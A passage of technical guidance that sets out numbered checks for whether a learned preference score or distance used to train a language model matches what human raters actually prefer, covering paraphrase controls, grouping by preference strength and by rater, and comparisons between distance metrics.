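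Low accuracy on both sets suggests noisy labels, too little data or a policy that can't represent the preferences. Low accuracy only on the new outputs means the scores don't carry over to what the model now writes, so the next comparisons should use those outputs. The same raters can also compare the model's outputs with the starting model's, and the win rate shows whether accurate scores have led to better writing.

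2. **Control the wording.** Paraphrase the preferred response. Then rewrite the rejected one so that it keeps the preferred response's wording as far as possible but has the rejected response's flaw. Have raters confirm that their preference survives the rewriting, and score the new pair. A large drop in accuracy means that the score depends on surface wording. A separate explicit reward model is then a safer judge, and paraphrased pairs are worth adding to the training data. If the distance comes from a text encoder, the encoder needs retraining on triplets in which wording and preference conflict.

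3. **Group the results by strength of preference.** Ask raters how much better the preferred response is, in money or on a fixed scale. Accuracy should rise with strength. If it doesn't, the score is probably tracking something that raters care little about, and errors on the strongest preferences deserve attention first. If accuracy rises but the margins don't, the scores may still be good enough to rank responses to one prompt, but not to decide which prompts matter most.

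4. **Group the results by rater.** Accuracy well below 50% for one group, when it is high for others, points to a real difference in taste that more data of the same kind won't remove. Retraining on a different mix of the same comparisons is a further check. If the ranking of responses changes, it depends on the choice of alternatives as well as on the raters. The options then are separate scores for each group or an explicit decision about how to combine them.

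5. **Repeat the scoring and a short training run under a second distance.** Start with the pairs that the two distances rank in opposite orders and show those to raters, because the other pairs can't tell the distances apart. If raters mostly side with one distance, use it. If they split evenly, neither distance captures what they care about, and it makes more sense to learn a metric from their judgements. If the two training runs produce clearly different outputs while both losses fall, the distance is deciding something that the comparisons left open. An ordinary language model has no distance to swap, but replacing summed log-probabilities with per-token averages is a similar test.
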